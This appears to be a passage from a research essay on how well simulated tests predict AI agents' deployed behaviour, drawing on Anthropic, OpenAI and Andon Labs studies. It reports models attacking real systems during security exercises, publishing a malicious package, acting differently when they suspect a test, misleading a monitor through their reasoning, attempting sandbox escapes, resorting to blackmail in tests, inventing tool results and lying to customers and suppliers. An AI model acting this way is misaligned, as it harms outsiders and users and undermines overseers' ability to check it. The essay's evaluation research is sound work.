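| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The result for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results. It might be more careful on the real internet, in which case 32% is too high.

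Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often and attacked much less, so they may be better behaved or just better at noticing tests. The models also differ in their training, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from awareness of being tested.

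Awareness also makes a good result weaker evidence. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which would normally mean that its true rate is below about 1%. But if it suspected an alignment test in 90% of those runs, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and zero attempts in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

A low attack rate can also reflect a lack of skill. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mostly said the attack was harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's rate seems more likely to rise if attacking becomes easier.

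### Changing what a model believes

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents, involving seven runs in total. In each incident, a Claude model broke into or attacked real outside systems during a security exercise. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic had first reported that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

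Anthropic's researchers replayed three of the incidents, starting from key moments, and changed the evidence the model saw. In one, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model had broken into a stranger's system after its assigned target shut down.

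| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
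| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted against the company in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Never acted against the company |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the system was real | Stopped in 100%, compared with 14% after a neutral sentence |
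| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the system was simulated | Never stopped |

The three models responded differently. The research model's behavior depended heavily on whether its reasoning called the system real. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real and assumed it had permission, so only evidence about permission made a difference. Hints changed Mythos 5's statements but not its actions, and only a plain statement that the system was real stopped the upload. That result is ambiguous, because suddenly announcing that a system is real may also suggest that somebody wants the model to stop.

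Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the system was real when it wasn't busy with the task. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted a result that way about 1% of the time. This is further evidence against the innocent explanation, since a general habit of assuming a simulation should have affected the copies too.

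Mythos 5 also admitted possible real-world harm more often when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the reply (27% of answers, up from 13%). People often give more generously when an experimenter can see them, whereas Mythos 5 was less candid when it thought someone would read its answer. The promise might also have suggested which answer the researcher wanted.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. This may partly explain why corrections in the notes had so little effect in the UK replays, where the model read them once and then worked for up to 50 turns.

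A model's claim that nothing is real can also mislead the system that checks its behavior. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. A grader that accepts such claims could similarly pass a model that misbehaved throughout a test.

### How well the replicas agree

Anthropic's tests before release had given no sign of misbehavior this serious. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved by permitted means. Anthropic has since built such an exercise and run each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

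These rates are much higher than in the UK scenarios, where Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 attempted an attack in 1% of runs or less. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehavior. But in both tests, Mythos 5 had the highest rate of these four models and Opus 4.8 the second highest, with the other two close together, so tests of similar situations can produce fairly similar rankings even when the rates differ widely.

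The agreement disappears when the situation changes. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to get out of a restricted computing environment during ordinary programming and data work. Across the eight models that took both tests, the rank correlation between escape attempts and harmful actions in the security exercise is zero. Mythos 5.1 had the third-highest rate of harmful actions but never tried to get out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried most often and ranked in the middle for harmful actions. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, but the result fits the view that a test predicts behavior mainly in situations similar to the test.

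### Misconduct when the model thinks nobody is real

Järviniemi and colleagues advise researchers to count misconduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the situation as a simulation, because models have described real people that way and attacked them. OpenAI has also reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is mostly real. A model that behaves badly whenever it takes people to be simulated could therefore harm real people by mistake.

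The best objection is that a model in a simulated test is right to think the situation is fake. Someone robbing a bank in a video game gives us little reason to expect a real robbery. In every run of Anthropic's security exercise where a model caused severe harm, the model treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake in its reasoning. A model that is willing to do anything in a simulation but takes great care whenever a person might be real would look dangerous in this exercise and still be safe in deployment.

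One reply is that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if every target was fake. That makes them evidence that the model will disobey its instructions in order to finish a task, but weaker evidence that it would knowingly hurt someone.

A stronger reply is that a model like this is safe only if it can tell a simulation from reality. Suppose it misbehaves only when it thinks that nobody is real. Then

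real rate of misconduct = share of real situations it mistakes for simulations × rate of misconduct when it thinks it is in one.

Suppose a test shows a model misbehaving in 80% of the tempting situations it believes are simulated. If it mistakes 0.76% of the tempting situations it meets in deployment for simulations, those mistakes will lead it to misbehave in about 0.6% of them. If it makes the mistake half the time, the rate is 40%. The test result is the same in both cases because the test doesn't measure how often the model mistakes real situations for simulations.

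The institute's advice is therefore sound as a reason to investigate a model, since a high rate in a suspected simulation means the model could do real harm if it mistook a real situation for a simulated one. But the objection is right that the test rate can't forecast behavior, or rank models that differ in how often they make that mistake. Developers have to measure those mistakes separately. They also have to do so while the model is working on a long task, because Mythos 5 recognized most of the evidence when Anthropic showed it one piece at a time, but almost none of it during the attack.

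## Which design features make a simulated test more informative

Not every change that made the Barcelona dictator game more realistic improved its predictions. A more realistic AI test isn't automatically more informative either, so each feature needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence is indirect. Researchers have usually measured whether models can tell the simulation from real use, or how much a result changes when they alter the feature. Few have checked whether a feature brings test results closer to behavior in deployment.

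### Realistic surroundings

Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the user and simulates the tools for another. On its own, the simulating model often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The researchers therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools, its pattern of requests and the way it manages long conversations.

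To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers collected records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, had a model summarize each task, and ran the summaries through the simulation. They then showed Claude models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most were right less than half the time.

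The models were much better at recognizing a simulated task when it offered a chance to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than those in the real transcripts. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion of the environment from suspicion of the task itself. A fake-looking file causes the first kind, which better engineering can fix. But a request to make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself may look like a test even if every file looks real, and researchers can't remove that suspicion without changing what they are testing.

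Suspicion that comes from the task itself may distort a test's result less. If a model suspects a test in 40% of simulated requests of this kind and in 40% of real ones, its suspicion affects its behavior equally in both, and the rate measured in the test still matches the rate in deployment. But if companies start giving models such work every day, the models may stop finding it suspicious, and an old result could become too favorable.

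The improvising model can also distort a test by adding ethical problems to a harmless task. Souly and colleagues had told it to look for misconduct, and it sometimes turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving students' homework for them. The tested models sometimes refused the altered task, so a count of refusals would partly reflect the improvising model's changes.

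*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a simulated research job when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A company that plans to call its assistant something else should therefore test it under that name.

### Realistic tools

An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one job, and the results depend on files, accounts and services outside the conversation. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model loose on live systems, because it might do the very harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model write the tool results, and gave it four aids:

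- the transcript of the original job, so that a repeated request gets the same result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where commands can run;
- a searchable database of past tool requests and results;
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

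When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were close to those in the real sessions. This is better evidence than fooling a judge, which doesn't prove that the tested model behaves as it would in real work. The match matters because differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT.

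The original transcript helps partly because it preserves failures, such as a service that briefly stops responding. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct, so a simulation in which everything works could make a model look better behaved than it is. The transcript helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is likely when the new model misbehaves in a new way.

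### Realistic users

Many tests of customer-service agents use a model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of 115 online-shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulated customers between two versions of an agent could mistake this gap for an improvement in the agent.

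Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. At these levels, the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs, so its simulated average on the 18 tasks was 50%. With Americans playing the customer, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the simulated rate was only about five points too high. These rates aren't comparable with the 67% or 76%, because the 18 tasks were harder than the full set.

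Some errors were larger than that average. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Luck probably explains some of the first gap, since an agent can easily fail a fairly hard task five times in a row, but it is a poor explanation for the second. The agent also did worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with a single simulated customer can't reveal.

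| | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's turns with polite phrases | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Customer's turns with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Failures that were the agent's fault | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Failures that were the customer's fault | 40.0% | 62.2% |

*The last two rows come from 45 failed conversations of each kind.*

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people and found similar faults. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, where a person might have complained. More capable models did not reliably produce more realistic customers.

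Both studies measured whether the agent finished its task, not whether it was honest. But a customer who never complains probably gives the agent less reason to lie. For example, an agent that has promised the wrong refund has little reason to hide the mistake if nobody objects.

### One agent or a team

Developers often test a model alone and then deploy several copies that work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

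Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents sacrificed. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, the largest gap among five models. The same model had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the job was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. A developer therefore can't estimate how a team will behave by testing one agent and subtracting a fixed amount.

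Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none checks the whole. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviors might just be signs of a careful run, and in the news job they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. But sepsis teams did about as well as single agents when the researchers made one programmer responsible for safety and had the manager write down the safety requirements.

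Agents may also share resources while working for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a separate agent for each person. When the groups shared a computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single one achieved 64%. As separate agents, models from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 never did. A test with only one user couldn't have shown this difference between the models.

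Some apparent misconduct in teams of agents comes from the software that connects them. In another of the simulations, agents placed a group order and often ignored one person's special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in about a third to a half of cases it hadn't received it before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the orders unchanged. A team test should therefore copy how messages travel in deployment, or evaluators may blame the model for a delay.

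Agents can harm a group without interfering with one another. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which 129 of 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. It recommends testing whole populations of agents, because choices that look sensible individually can still produce a poor result for the group.

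### Keeping the test out of training

A realistic test loses much of its value if developers train the model to pass it. Kutasov and colleagues studied tests in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved.

| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the test |
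|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two copies scored nearly the same on the test, but the one trained on advice behaved better in a separate, broader assessment. A developer who saw only the test scores would have thought them equally safe. Training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate audits, and the test no longer predicted even the direction of the change.

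The audits were simulations too, so the experiment doesn't show how either copy would act in deployment. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways.

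Test cases can end up in a model's training data by accident. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so that training couldn't have included them. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by trying many methods and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs and a developer tries 20 methods that make no difference, testing each with 200 runs. With the best-scoring method, the model will misbehave in about 6% of runs, purely by luck. To find out whether an improvement is real, the developer needs a second test that isn't used until the choice of method is final.

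### A test for a refund agent

A company still needs a test for the specific job its agent will do, because a shop can't work out from a general score how many customers its agent will mislead. There is some evidence that models have a general tendency to behave well. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, ran 24 models through 904 scenarios, and models that did well in one category, such as honesty, mostly did well in the others. But the same model graded every category, which may have made the scores more alike.

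Suppose the shop wants to predict how often its refund agent will cost customers money by telling them something false about a refund the policy allows. The shop should first decide what it is testing. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish comparing models inside one fixed setup from comparing complete agents. The shop's customers will deal with a complete agent, so the test should include everything that will run after release.

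| What to match | How the test does it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Uses the full system prompt, with the agent's public name and any order to hold down refunds |
| Requests | Draws a random sample of recent refund conversations and removes personal details |
| Tools | Runs a copy of the order database, including its usual delays and errors |
| Customers | Uses real people for part of the sample, and several simulated customers that the shop has compared with them |
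| Other agents | Includes any agents that check for fraud or send payments, with the same message delays |

A random sample will contain few strong temptations, so the shop should add more and reweight the results. Suppose 5% of real requests are tempting, perhaps because the refund is large. If the agent misleads customers in 8% of these and 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. If half the test requests were tempting, the raw rate would be about 4%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.5% again.

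The shop should then vary one thing at a time while keeping the requests the same. It could add or remove the instruction to limit refunds, change the size of the refund, or make the customer angry, unsure of the policy, or a speaker of another dialect. It should also try several wordings of the prompt.

#### Checking the grader

Tests can reward agents for doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review in which agents that took no action passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. In the refund test, an agent could avoid lying by never replying, or avoid wrongful refusals by approving every request. The shop should run both kinds of agent as controls and count unanswered requests and unjustified refunds separately. It should also include an agent instructed to stall customers with false excuses.

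A model can grade the conversations, but the shop has to check it on this particular fault. The scores from Petrova and Burden's grader had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, but the grader agreed poorly with people about which specific faults had occurred. Caban proposes an agreement of at least 0.80 for tests that decide a release, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That threshold is a judgment about acceptable risk, and even a grader that meets it can mislead when the fault is rare.

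Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations contain a harmful falsehood. The grader catches 45 of them and wrongly flags about 100 (1%) of the other 9,950. It reports 145 cases, almost three times the true number. If the shop then halves the number of conversations with harmful falsehoods, the reported number falls only to about 122. People should therefore check every flagged conversation, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the grader misses.

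#### What would count against the test

The shop would have reason to doubt the test before release if the deliberately dishonest agent scored about as well as the ordinary one, or if the predicted rate changed greatly when the shop swapped one simulated customer for another.

The shop should also write down, before release, which live results would show that the test had failed. If the test predicts a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 live conversations should contain about 50 harmful falsehoods, and the count would usually fall between 36 and 64 by chance. The shop might decide that a count below 25 or above 100 means the test got the *level* wrong.

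The shop could check *direction* by instructing the agent, in its prompt, to quote the refund policy. If this halves the rate in the test, the shop can use the new prompt for a random half of its live customers. With 10,000 conversations in each group, the shop would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the live rate clearly stayed the same or rose, the test would have failed on direction.

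To check *rank*, the shop needs at least two agents that are good enough to use, since it shouldn't expose customers to an agent it expects to mislead them. The test fails on rank if the agent that did clearly better in the test does clearly worse with customers.

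## Comparing forecasts made before release with behavior afterwards

A shop could forecast how its refund agent will behave, release it, and then count what it does. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT, and its results are the most direct evidence on whether a simulated test predicts how a model behaves in use. Its method, called deployment simulation, runs an unreleased model on real past conversations. Williams and colleagues applied it to the "Thinking" versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

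### How OpenAI makes a forecast

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. A grading model checks every reply for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast, and the researchers then freeze the forecast and the grading instructions.
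5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for inventing a tool's output, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 real replies. The rate needs no conversion because the prompts are sampled from ordinary traffic rather than chosen to cause trouble.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover harmful replies, such as hateful content or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates of misbehavior may be different in those cases.

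The four models allow three forecasts, because each of the later three can replay its predecessor's conversations. Two of the forecasts were retrospective, and only the one for GPT-5.4 was blind. The team registered it on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered an updated forecast on April 20. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results that would test the forecast.

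### Predicting direction

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, which consisted of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 cases over the three releases.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation got the direction right | Difficult prompts got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
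| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than the difficult prompts did, while neither method did much better than guessing on small ones. The difficult prompts missed six large changes, but three of those misses were ties. All three concerned extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. Without those cases, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7 out of 10. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

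The difficult prompts could also make a problem look solved when it wasn't. GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 failed none. From the relationship between test and real rates in earlier models, the researchers forecast 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. Training may have fixed the failures on these prompts without affecting similar ones elsewhere.

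The simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when it misestimates the rate itself, because the researchers compare simulated rates for the old and new models. An error that affects both equally cancels out. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 12.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 20.2 with GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0.

### Predicting level

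The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong.

| Behavior (incidents per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have done work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
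| States as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but presents this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. False claims about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. In the last row, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Across all three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for rare and common behaviors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some behaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation was about 0.88. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, without running the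 simulation, would have given a correlation of 0.87 and also a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The researchers had registered this no-change assumption in advance as the rival to beat. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real results would be if it were true:

*S* = −[*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the forecast rate, *r* is the real rate and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

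A few common behaviors largely decided this result. Under this formula, the 2.5-fold error on false statements of fact counts for more than the 21-fold error on the calculator trick, which is rarer. The simulation would have had the better average if false statements of fact were left out, though it would have done much worse without its success on tool results.

The simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so it can't pick the better method for each one.

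The simulation also predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did, in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results. The forecasts made before release had a smaller advantage that wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

### Why the largest errors came from the test environment

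A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the system the model runs on. To separate these causes, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations.

Suppose a behavior has a rate of 10 when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, 12 when it replays its own, and 30 in real use. A forecast based on the first rate would be too low by a factor of 3. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2, since the model and the simulation are the same in the first two cases. The simulation accounts for a factor of 2.5, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same in the last two.

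In the real data, inaccuracies in the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for the calculator trick. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the inaccuracies arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

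These errors probably have little to do with scrutiny, since GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. They fit the matching view better, and they show how close the match may need to be. Although the users' messages were real, technical differences that no user would notice changed some rates severalfold.

The real rate also changes over time. For a typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to system prompts. A forecast that is accurate one week can therefore be wrong the next. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the newest conversations might help.

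The same grader checks the simulated and real replies, so close agreement between their misconduct rates shows that the replies are similar. It doesn't show that either rate is correct. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie everywhere, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both leave out those lies.

The audit for new misbehavior has had one success, in hindsight: it would have found the calculator trick, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. It found no new kind of misbehavior in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers calculate that it would probably have found any kind that occurs in more than about 3 per 100,000 conversations, assuming it never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

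### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether public ones could substitute for them. The public conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older models in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

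The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time. A correlation of about 0.42 would give the same accuracy. That correlation is much higher than the average of 0.14 for economic games, but well below the 0.65 for the closely matched charity game.

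Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked five OpenAI models within each category. The rankings from WildChat replays had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings in real use. GPT-5.1 used the calculator trick about as often in the replays as in real use, although the WildChat conversations were more than a year older than the model.

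The WildChat forecasts were least accurate in the six categories most closely related to work with tools, where the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses may account for much of that figure, since 95% of all WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Still, most WildChat conversations are short chats without tools, so if the matching view is right, the forecasts should fail in these categories.

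Sheahan and Carroll also compared companies. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misbehavior. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the program that uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that models differ in some general way that appears in both ordinary chats and extreme tests. But Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, and both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. The comparison also lacks real-use data from the other three companies.

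### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample will usually miss a very rare failure, however serious it is. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that at least one appears in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the model then handled a billion conversations in real use, the failure would occur about 100 times. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that developers still need tests designed to provoke rare failures.

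Developers can measure a rare failure by replaying relatively few conversations, but only if they can tell in advance which requests are dangerous. Suppose the model fails only when a user asks it to delete a database, which happens in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and it gets 1% of those requests wrong. A billion past conversations would include about 10,000 such requests. Replaying only those would produce about 100 failures, and multiplying 1% by 1 in 100,000 would give the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. Replaying past conversations can't reveal failures that depend on a new ability, such as sending payments, that nobody could ask the old model to use.

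### A vending business in simulation and in reality

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT each cover a single reply. The closest comparison for a job that lasts months comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety and has had models run vending businesses in simulation and in real offices.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the simulation, in which a model orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. In Andon Labs' newer *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. Anthropic's real shop, Project Vend, followed in 2025, partly to find out how well the simulated results carry over. By August 2025, seven real machines had served more than 500 people at AI companies and similar firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

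Accounts of the simulation and of the real shops both describe false statements and the handling of refunds.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied for profit in the simulation, mainly to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. The same model never attacked an outsider in the UK security scenarios, so its good behavior there did not extend to honesty in business.

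In the real shops, agents lied mainly to customers, to please them. Andon Labs reports that practically every example of deception it found was of this kind. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and invented technical details when a staff member challenged it. Another agent, asked for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, made up the findings and a link to the file. Anthropic found that its shopkeeper had for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

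Agents therefore made things up in both the simulation and the real shops, but they deceived different people for different reasons. A company preparing for the simulated lies would check its agent's emails to suppliers, but most of the real false statements were in chats with customers.

The simulation and the real shop differed on refunds. In the simulation, TechRepublic reports, Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In the real shop, Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to make the business stricter. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. That agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

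The real shop ran on older models, and other differences could also explain this contrast. Models in the simulation have been instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance, while the real shop's agent was instructed to make profits by stocking popular products, according to the prompt quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. The real customers were also unusual in that many enjoyed trying to trick the agent. In the shop's first phase, the agent couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, so the agent had no outside supplier to cheat.

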